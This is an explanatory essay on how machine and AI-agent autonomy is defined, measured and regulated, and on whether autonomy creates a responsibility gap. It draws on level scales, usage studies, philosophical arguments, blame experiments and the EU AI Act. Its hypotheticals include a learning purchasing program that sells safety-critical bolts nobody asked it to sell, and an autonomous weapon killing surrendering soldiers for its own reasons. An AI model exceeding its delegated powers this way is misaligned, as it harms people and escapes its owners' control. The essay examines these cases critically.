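Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that a simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A home thermostat needs no help in a living room but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. This objection only partly applies to J3016, because a level 4 feature comes with stated conditions in which it works.

### The case for levels

People who buy, build or regulate machines need a short way to say how autonomous a machine is. Huang, Messina and Albus, in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the spread of unmanned vehicles makes standard definitions and metrics critical. Without them, a buyer who asks for a "highly autonomous" vehicle can't easily check whether she got one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites J3016 as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry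 practice.

Huang and colleagues accept that autonomy depends on many factors, including the complexity of the task, the difficulty of the environment and the amount of human interaction. Mercier and colleagues object that ALFUS, a later framework that combines such factors, adds up measurements so different that the result is hard to interpret, and that someone has to choose how much weight to give each one.

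The weight given to each factor can change which of two robots ranks as more autonomous. Suppose we score both robots out of 10 on each factor. A mine robot gets 9 for its environment, 3 for its task and 3 for independence from people. A warehouse robot gets 2, 5 and 9. With equal weights, the warehouse robot is ahead by 5.3 to 5. If the environment counts for half and the other factors for a quarter each, the mine robot is ahead by 6 to 4.5.

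Researchers have also used levels to plan experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested several levels on a control task because designers had usually given each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. Supporters of intermediate levels hoped these levels would keep operators involved and aware of what was happening. It is doubtful how well such results carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that there may be a frustrating gap between what levels-of-automation models predict and what operators of complex systems do.

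Levels of autonomy work best as labels for arrangements that people have already described. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) sets out three competing scales, so a label is useful only if the people using it know which scale it comes from.

### A measure based on prediction

A measure calculated from a system's behavior would seem to depend less on judgment. The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed one in 2010. He treats a system as autonomous from its environment to the extent that knowing the system's past improves a prediction of its future based on the environment's past. A system that its environment fully controls gets a low score, as does one that behaves at random.

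Let $x_t$ be the size of a program's order in week $t$, and let $e_t$ be the number of bolts the workshop used that week, both measured as differences from their averages.

1. Predict each order from past use alone, and call the variance of the errors $V_{\text{without}}$.
2. Predict each order from past use and past orders together, and call the variance of the errors $V_{\text{with}}$.
3. Compare the two:

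$$\text{autonomy} = \ln \frac{V_{\text{without}}}{V_{\text{with}}}.$$

The score is 0 if the program's own past adds nothing to the prediction. Now suppose that use varies at random from week to week with a variance of 1, and that $u_t$ is a random disturbance that nobody can predict. Three programs follow different rules:

| Program | Rule | Variance of $u_t$ | $V_{\text{without}}$ | $V_{\text{with}}$ | Autonomy |
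|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows habit | $x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + u_t$ | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Follows need | $x_{t+1} = 0.8e_t + u_t$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Orders at random | $x_{t+1} = u_t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The orders of all three programs have a variance of 1. The workshop's use does not help predict the first program's orders, so predictions from use alone leave all of that variance unexplained. The program's previous order explains $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of the variance and leaves 0.36, and $\ln(1/0.36)$ is about 1.02.

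Most owners would prefer the second program, because it responds to what the workshop needs. The first gets a high score for repeating itself regardless of its surroundings, but this kind of independence makes it worse at its job.

A high score also doesn't show that a system's goals are its own. The first program's score would be the same whether a programmer or the program itself had chosen the number 0.8. A clockmaker decides what a clock does, but an accurate clock would still score very high, because the position of its hands predicts their next position and nothing else in the room does.

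The score depends on what we include in the environment, so measuring autonomy this way still requires judgment. Suppose the owner emails the program a target each week, the program orders almost exactly that amount, and each week's target has a correlation of 0.8 with the next. If we leave out the emails, last week's order is a good guide to this week's, and the program scores about 1. If we include them, it scores about 0, because her targets explain the orders.

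Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 2008, based on information theory, and identified another difficulty. When a system acts on its environment, the environment's past partly reflects what the system did. A room may be warm now because the thermostat turned on the heating an hour ago. If the room's temperature predicts what the thermostat will do next, we can't tell from the data alone whether to attribute that action to the room or to the thermostat.

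### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents built on language models have prompted new scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Each of its five levels corresponds to a role for the user, shown here with an agent that buys bolts.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
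|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner plans the purchase, and the agent suggests suppliers or drafts emails |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can edit the agent's plan or take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, but asks for her preferences and advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it needs something such as a password or her consent to a large payment |
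| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

Levels 3 and 4 can look similar because the agent asks questions at both. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from a supplier, while at level 4 it names a supplier and asks for a yes or no.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe the same imaginary agent at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request, and change only how it involves the user. A capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, and even a weak agent can work with a lot of autonomy on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

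They are right that a developer can lower an agent's autonomy without changing the model, for example by adding an approval step. Removing that step from an agent that needs it raises the agent's autonomy by their definition, but the result is what Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. So the developer can choose the level of autonomy, but which levels are sensible depends on the agent's capability.

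The user in this scheme may be another program. A purchasing agent at level 1 could take all its orders from a scheduling agent, with no person involved. A low level therefore doesn't guarantee human control. The scale also doesn't cover where goals come from, since the user makes the initial request at every level.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these. To check the level, they propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and a user then gives it more and more help until it reaches a pass mark. The level depends on the least help the agent needs to pass.

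This test doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. Suppose two agents pass only when someone advises them on the grade of steel. The first lacks the knowledge to choose a grade, while the second has it but its developer made it wait for advice. Both would be at level 3, but only the second agent's developer chose that level. A better model might raise the first agent's level even if its developer didn't change how the agent involves the user.

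Other recent scales rank different things. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which a level 1 system can do a single automated task and a level 2 system can do a range of them. Version A would stay at level 1 even if it ran unsupervised for years. The compendium also describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role, which is collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a level 3 agent has full autonomy in some conditions and can decide when to return control to a person. "Level 3 autonomy" thus has at least three meanings for AI agents, besides its meaning for cars.

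### Reading autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, graded agents by reading the code that connects a language model to its tools and users. This takes fewer resources than a live test and avoids any harm the agent might do during one. They rated five attributes of each of ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

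| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated lower / middle / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Environment | Limited access to the internet and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
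| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

Many of these ratings come from particular settings. For example, AutoGen has a setting that controls whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only when it is about to finish. Most developers kept the framework's default settings for oversight, so whoever chooses the defaults affects the autonomy of many agents.

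Three researchers rated each application. Cihon and colleagues report the raters' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.67 for orchestration, but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add their own tools that the framework's settings don't show.

Code can also give a misleading picture of human oversight. An application may have one agent that always consults the user and many others that never do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several searches. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Code also cannot show whether the user reads what she approves.

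The first two attributes concern what an agent can affect, which Feng and colleagues would count mostly as agency. The calculator agent would get a fairly low autonomy rating for actions but a high one for human involvement, because it never consults anyone. Five separate ratings show this difference, which a total would hide.

### How much autonomy do people give their agents?

Records of use can show what people let agents do in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' systems. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

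| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which all actions have automatic approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% by their 750th session |
| Turns that users interrupt | About 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Customers' tool calls with some apparent safeguard | 80% |
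| Customers' tool calls with a person apparently involved | 73% |
| Customers' tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

Experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic argues that they stop checking each action beforehand and watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Longer turns would also give them more time to interrupt.

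Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. If so, the developer's design, which Feng and colleagues emphasize, is only part of the explanation. For example, two owners could use the same purchasing agent with the same settings and still give it very different amounts of freedom.

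The longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined and others had returned from holiday projects to ordinary work. The trend may therefore partly reflect who was using the product.

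Anthropic also had Claude score the risk and autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10. The two scores can diverge for groups of similar actions. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five user roles and recommends stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy. Anyone who relied on the level alone could choose controls that don't match the risk.

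The study has several limits, most of which Anthropic states itself.

- It covers one company's models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls.
- Claude made the classifications, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below 73 percent.
- Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.
- A customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

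Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. The study advises against rules requiring people to approve every action, which would make the company's products slower to use. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them against the underlying records. A later report by Anthropic extends the data on Claude Code to April 2026, with about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but it has the same weakness.

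### Why task length is a measure of capability

METR, an organization that tests AI models, publishes a figure that people often take for a measure of autonomy. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent chance of success. Newer models have since done better. To get this figure, METR records how long people need for each task and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

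$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is $h$, because the chance is one half when $t = h$.

The hours in this figure measure how long a person would take to do the task, and the model might need only a few minutes. The formula also has no term for supervision. METR lets every model work with the same freedom, without human interaction, so the results differ only in how well the models use that freedom.

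An agent can therefore have a long time horizon and little autonomy, or the reverse. If the owner makes Claude Opus 4.5 ask permission before every command, its time horizon in METR's tests stays the same. Version A could run for ten years without supervision, even though each of its tasks would take a clerk only a minute.

Anthropic notes that its longest turns, at around 42 minutes, are much shorter than METR's five hours. It warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but still suggests that people give models less freedom than they could handle. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because METR's tests have no real consequences and its figure allows the model to fail half the time. People would have good reason to supervise a model that failed that often in real work.

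## Does an agent's autonomy reduce human responsibility?

A machine's autonomy can reduce the blame a person deserves for harm the machine does, but it is a much weaker excuse for refusing to explain or repair that harm. Suppose version C of the bolt program, which learns from experience, drops a reliable supplier for a cheaper one that sells weaker bolts. A rack built by the workshop then collapses and injures a customer. People who ask who is responsible could mean any of four things.

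- Causal responsibility belongs to whatever contributed to the injury. C's order was a cause, and so was the weight on the rack.
- Blameworthiness means deserving resentment or punishment. It usually requires that someone knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have acted differently.
- Answerability is the duty to explain what happened and why.
- The duty to repair is the duty to compensate the customer or prevent the next accident.

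A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. If a woman's well-trained dog unexpectedly breaks a neighbor's window, she may have to pay for it even though she did nothing wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap", mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. His argument therefore seems to remove the duty to pay along with the blame, although its premises mainly concern blame.

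### The argument from learning machines

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how a device behaves in normal use, and the user takes over control of it. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding isn't part of a candle's normal behavior.

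Machines that learn while people use them don't fit this division. Matthias describes a 90-floor office tower with sixteen elevators. The control program has to keep learning because traffic changes, for example when there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor. It learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if its performance improves overall. Suppose an elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the program had changed its own settings since installation. The argument has four steps:

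1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. When a machine learns during use, its manufacturer and operator can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Nobody else has enough control either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up these machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

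The second premise is often true of particular actions, but people can still foresee a risk without knowing when the harm will happen. Suppose each of C's orders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in dangerous bolts, and C places ten orders a month. Over five years, the chance of at least one dangerous order is

$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 0.45.$$

The owner can't predict which order will be dangerous, but if she knows these figures, she can't claim the accident was unforeseeable. We blame drunk drivers on the same basis, although they don't know whom they will hit.

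Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because knowing that 97 percent of elevators perform well doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. He is right about that, but the first premise doesn't require a guarantee. He also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without adequate warnings. This concession is important because it allows someone to be responsible for creating a risk even if they didn't control the machine when the harm occurred.

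### The argument from autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an unmanned aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It doesn't misidentify them. It has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues as follows:

1. To fight a war justly, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
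2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the buyers of the danger, or if the weapon made a choice they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander isn't responsible if the weapon really chose its own target.
4. The weapon isn't responsible, because we can blame only what we could punish, and we can't punish a machine that doesn't suffer.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons.

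Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which no one is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

The first half of the second premise doesn't create a gap in responsibility. Sparrow himself says that when programmers warn an army that a weapon may attack the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the commander can escape responsibility too.

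A commander who deploys a merely unpredictable weapon is still responsible for what it does. Sparrow compares her to an officer who fires long-range artillery and accepts the risk that some shells will miss. But he thinks this comparison overlooks what is special about an autonomous weapon, which acts on internal states that work like desires and beliefs, so the commander's orders influence its choice without determining it. He admits that the sense in which it could have chosen otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious".

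### Which kind of autonomy creates a gap?

The two arguments look different when we apply them to the various meanings of "autonomous".

| Meaning of "autonomous" | Effect on human foresight and control | Could the machine deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Works unsupervised | Nobody can step in at the time, but people may be able to predict what it does | No |
| Learns | People can't predict some of its actions, but may be able to estimate the risk | No |
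| Doesn't depend on others | People can't stop it by withholding something it needs | No |
| Has its own motives | People can't set its goals directly, unless they can edit its motives | Perhaps, if it also understands moral reasons |

In Version A, the owner can predict every order, which shows that unsupervised operation doesn't create a gap by itself. But Matthias gives an example in which distance alone removes responsibility. Radio signals take 20 minutes to reach a vehicle on Mars, so the technician steering it isn't to blame if it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The vehicle in this first version of his example doesn't learn. He says that nobody is responsible for its loss and society shares the cost, as it does with other accidents.

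Learning does more to weaken foresight, but it doesn't make a machine blameworthy. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* argues that the ability to learn is decisive for assigning moral responsibility to robots. But learning doesn't seem to be enough. C learns which suppliers deliver late, but it doesn't understand that injuring a customer is wrong. Formosa and colleagues describe a standard view on which a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognize moral requirements. A bear that steals food from campers acts on purpose, and may well have learned where they keep it, but it lacks both abilities.

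A machine with motives of its own would be a better candidate for blame. In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) distinguish keeping a robot's behavior within permissible limits from giving it the abilities needed for moral interaction. They argue that only a robot with those abilities would be fully autonomous, and that it would need motivations on which moral emotions could build. Version D's drives don't give it anything like guilt or concern for the people it affects, so thrift could lead D to cheat a customer without making it any more blameworthy than C.

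### How the argument shifts between meanings

For the gap argument to work on weapons, "autonomous" has to mean at least two things. Sparrow relies mainly on learning and unpredictability to explain why programmers lose control, but to explain why the commander isn't responsible, he needs a weapon that acts for ends of its own. A weapon could learn to recognize tanks without having any such ends, and in that respect it would be like the artillery. If it had its own ends and understood what it was doing, it would be much closer to something we could blame.

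Sparrow replies that there is a middle ground, and compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make real choices that their commanders don't fully control, but they don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to be fully responsible. Machines could likewise have enough autonomy to separate their actions from a commander's, but not enough to deserve blame.

The comparison supports his claim that such agents can exist, but not his conclusion about commanders. Most people think an officer who gives a child a rifle bears heavy responsibility for what the child does with it, although the officer doesn't control each shot, because children can't be trusted to decide when to shoot. Even among adults, one person's free choice doesn't remove another's responsibility. If a shopkeeper hires someone to burn down a rival's shop, both are to blame.

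*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument, because it presupposes a middle ground that the paper considers incoherent. That seems too strong, since the middle ground is at least imaginable. The problem is Sparrow's assumption that an agent's autonomy leaves no responsibility for anyone else.

A narrower version of the gap argument still holds. Suppose the makers of C tested it carefully, its owner set sensible limits and checked its orders, and the risk was small enough to be worth taking. C then does something harmful that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Nobody deserves blame, although the harm resulted from something that looks like a bad decision. This gap in blameworthiness depends on learning rather than motives. The workshop may still have to explain the accident and compensate the customer.

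Accidents for which nobody is to blame already happen, but learning machines could make them more common. They could also spread the relevant knowledge among so many people that none of them knows enough to foresee the harm. If such cases became routine in war, Sparrow's first premise would still apply, since he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. But we can't work out from the definition of autonomy alone how often weapons would commit atrocities even though people had taken every reasonable precaution, so we would need evidence.

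### Who should answer when nobody is to blame?

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that a machine can be accountable for a harm without being responsible for it. They treat something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can act without direct outside prompting, and can adapt its rules through experience. Such an agent can be the source of a moral harm even though it has no intentions that could be praised or blamed. People can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. C would qualify as an agent in this sense, and its owner could correct how it rates suppliers without considering whether it feels remorse.

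This reply usefully separates fixing a machine from punishing it, but it doesn't close the gap. Deleting C would prevent its next bad order, but it wouldn't pay the customer's medical bills. An injured person may also want an explanation from someone who could have acted differently.

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argue that technology doesn't determine who provides that explanation. When people delegate tasks to machines, they also decide who will supervise the machines, test them and answer for the results. A gap can then be a sign that they made these decisions badly. If the workshop lets C choose suppliers without asking anyone to inspect the bolts, the missing inspection, as well as C's learning, helps explain why nobody noticed the weak ones.

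In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This could work well for the duties to answer for harm and repair it, because people often take on such duties by agreement. It works less well for blame. If a general makes this promise and a weapon then carries out a bombing that nobody could have foreseen, the victims have someone to hold to account, but the promise doesn't show that she did wrong. Sparrow worries that blaming officers in such cases would be unfair. The general might still have been wrong to make the promise without finding out what the weapon could do.

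Sven Nyholm (2018) objects to treating machines as if they acted alone. He grants that self-driving cars and military robots may exercise limited agency, but people assign their goals, supervise them and can stop or redesign them. He therefore sees humans and machines as acting together under human direction. On this view, it is usually much harder to determine which people are responsible than whether anyone is.

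Nyholm's description fits B and C well, because their owner sets their goals and can replace them if she dislikes the results. It fits D less well, because D formed the goal of selling surplus bolts for its own reasons. Still, someone decided to run D, and someone can presumably switch it off. The remaining version of the gap argument is harder for Nyholm to answer, because the person directing a collaboration may direct it carefully and still be unlucky.

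### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons want people to keep "meaningful human control" over them. In the simplest interpretation, a person must approve each attack, but this may give that person little control. Sparrow points out that a fighter pilot may decide whether to fire by looking at a display where a computer has already marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer is wrong, the pilot lacks the knowledge to make the final decision well. Sparrow also expects pressure to remove human approval, because air combat may become too fast for people and an enemy can jam the radio link used to give it.

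Matthias sees a similar difficulty outside war. A program that diagnoses lung cancer might be most useful in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Requiring a senior pathologist to check every diagnosis would defeat the purpose of using it there.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer an account of meaningful human control that doesn't require constant supervision. They set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

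- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, as well as to relevant facts about its surroundings. C fails this condition if its owner cares about safety but C considers only price and delivery time.
- Tracing means that the system's conduct can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do and recognizes her own moral responsibility for its effects. C fails this condition if its developer has left, its owner doesn't know that it can change suppliers, and nobody else has taken over.

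An unsupervised system can satisfy both conditions. If C tests a sample from every new supplier and rejects weak bolts, and an engineer at the workshop understands the test and its limits, C may be under better human control than if the owner clicked "approve" on every order. The account borrows from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose work on control Matthias also uses for his first premise. The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as control than about whether responsibility requires it.

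The conditions give a designer a goal, but she may not be able to achieve it. It may be very hard to know whether a large learning system will respond to the right reasons in an untested situation. Still, if she knows that a system fails the conditions and releases it anyway, she can't use her lack of control over it as an excuse, because she controlled the decision to release it.

### Could a gap be a good thing?

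Some philosophers think the responsibility gap is real but not always bad. John Danaher argued in 2022 that people sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious wrong, and that making such choices imposes a moral and psychological burden. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will have to answer to somebody whatever she does. Leaving the choice to a machine might spare her some of that burden, so the resulting gap could be a benefit.

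The argument for letting a machine choose between patients supports relieving the doctor of blame she probably doesn't deserve anyway. It gives less reason to leave the families without an explanation, since the hospital would still have chosen the machine and the standard by which it ranks patients. There is also a danger that hospitals would use the machine for choices that are avoidable rather than tragic, such as those caused by their own failure to buy enough ventilators.

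Matthias also still defends the idea of a gap, although he now emphasizes a different obstacle. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This may be a serious problem, but it differs from the one in his original argument. If a company escapes responsibility because it is too powerful, there is somebody to hold responsible, but society has failed to do so.

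### What does the owner of the bolt program answer for?

An owner who delegates a task and leaves decisions to the program is still responsible. She answers less for individual orders and more for her instructions, the limits she set and the checks she arranged. In the table, she runs the workshop, and its weak bolts have injured a customer.

| Version | What she left open | What she has to answer for |
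|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, because the delegation is closed | The fixed rule, including continued use of the same supplier |
| B | The supplier, amount and timing | Setting a budget but no minimum strength for the bolts |
| C | The same, and how to make these choices | The same, and whether anyone checked what C had learned |
| D | The same, and which goals to pursue | The decision to run a program with its own drives, and the powers she gave it |

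With version A, the owner shares this duty with the programmer who chose the supplier. The owner is also to blame if she kept the rule after customers complained about the bolts. With version B, her best excuse would be that no reasonable owner would have thought to specify the bolts' strength, which is hard to believe of someone who builds racks.

The owner has a better excuse if she used C. She might have specified everything sensible at the start, and C might still have learned to save money by buying bolts from firms that fake their test certificates. Whether she deserves blame then depends on how often a careful owner would have inspected the bolts. The developer may also have to explain why C learned to favor such firms.

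D could cause harm unrelated to any task she delegated. Suppose it sells surplus bolts to a neighbor, who uses them in a crane that collapses. She never asked D to sell anything, so she can't have given it bad instructions about selling. But D could make the sale only because she, or its designer, had given it access to the stock and a way to take payment. Even though D's own motives explain the sale, we still need to explain why nobody stopped it from selling safety-critical parts.

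### Do people blame humans less when a machine seems autonomous?

Experiments on blame measure how people judge responsibility, which may differ from how they should. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* summarizes an early study, published by Kim and Hinds in 2006, in which participants worked with a robot on a manufacturing task. Those with a more autonomous robot blamed the robot more, and blamed themselves and their co-workers less. When the robot explained its behavior, people blamed the other participants less but didn't blame the robot less.

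In a larger study that had a similar result, Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan showed 164 people descriptions of workplace accidents involving a human and a robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019). Participants usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot. If the robot was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it, they usually blamed the robot, NC State University reports. But the two descriptions differed in the human's job as well as the robot's abilities, so people may have blamed the human less simply because monitoring involves doing less.

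Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this problem by changing only the label. In their first study, 145 people each read eight short accounts of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. Four accounts involved an "autonomous robot" and four a "machine". On a seven-point scale, participants blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine, but their blame for the manager in charge of safety differed by only 0.03 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the manager ran from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.15, so the label shifted little blame, if any, away from managers.

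A second study with 143 people confirmed that the label increased blame for the machine. In the third study, 282 people read about a military robot that fatally wounded a girl during a raid. Half read that the robot had more sophisticated sensors and planning, and less human oversight.

| Average blame, from 1 to 7 | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
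| The commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| The technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Only the change in blame for the robot was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a slight shift of blame away from the operator. Even so, participants blamed both humans much more than the sophisticated robot, and blaming the robot more didn't noticeably reduce their blame of the officer.

Other experiments have found that blame can shift from one party to another. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in total on cases in which a human and a machine acted independently. Breaking a norm raised blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. In the third study, blaming one of them more led people to blame the other less. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*,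 found that people blamed users of autonomous vehicles less than drivers, and soldiers who handed their duties to robots less than soldiers who acted themselves. As the humans became less involved, participants redirected blame towards others.

These results are compatible if autonomy mainly reduces blame for the person whose work the machine has taken over. A driver who becomes a passenger no longer steers, but a safety manager has the same duty whether the workshop uses a robot or a loom. Dawtry and Callan may have strengthened this effect by telling participants that the manager was directly responsible for employees' safety. In a real accident, the main dispute may be over who had that duty.

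People can also underrate a machine's part in an accident. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues asked participants about cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When both failed to prevent a crash, participants blamed the machine less than if it had been in sole control. When only one made an error, participants blamed the one at fault equally, whether it was the human or the machine. They even assigned some blame to passengers in fully autonomous cars, perhaps because the passengers had chosen to get in.

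How a company presents its product may affect these judgments. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem more human* describes an experiment in which some participants read about an AI system with a name, an age, a height and a hobby. These details did not change how much control the company had over the system. But people who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more, and tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame.

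## Which definitions do laws and official policies use?

Most laws and official policies use the least demanding sense of "autonomous": a system qualifies if it can act without a person's direct involvement. They differ on whether it still qualifies while a person is monitoring it, and on how its autonomy affects people's legal responsibility. In the UK, a car's autonomy can protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution. California doesn't let defendants use an AI system's autonomy as an excuse.

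### The EU AI Act sets a low bar

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies mainly to "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines partly as systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, explains this autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention.

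The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), approved in draft that February and adopted in July, set a low threshold for autonomy. They exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that makes a recommendation from data someone typed in has enough autonomy, because nobody specified the exact output. By that standard, all four versions of the bolt program qualify, including version A with its fixed rule.

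Version A falls outside the Act for a different reason. An AI system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Act therefore separates automation from more capable systems by requiring inference, and autonomy plays almost no part in the distinction.

Versions B and C are harder to classify. The guidelines count an expert system that draws conclusions from encoded rules as AI, but they exclude a chess program that looks ahead by a standard search method. B compares suppliers by fixed methods, and a lawyer could liken it to either. Whether a version learns doesn't settle the matter, because the Act says that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, not that it must. The guidelines also exclude some programs that use past data, such as one that predicts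 a shop's daily sales from an average. If C only averages each supplier's past delays, it might be excluded too. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

Under the Act, an AI system also works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The Commission explains in its guidelines that a developer may encode an objective directly, or the objective may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The Commission calls these objectives internal to the system and distinguishes them from the provider's intended purpose. An internal objective in this sense is close to Franklin and Graesser's "own agenda", which an agent can also get from somebody else.

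Meeting the definition usually brings no duties, since the Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Most duties depend on what a system is for. A program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, even if a manager makes every decision. A program that buys bolts is normally not high-risk, even if it acts with great autonomy. Autonomy matters once a system is high-risk, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively, through measures suited to its risks, level of autonomy and context. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. It apparently did not change the definition, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12* still gave the original wording in late August.

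### A car that nobody has to watch

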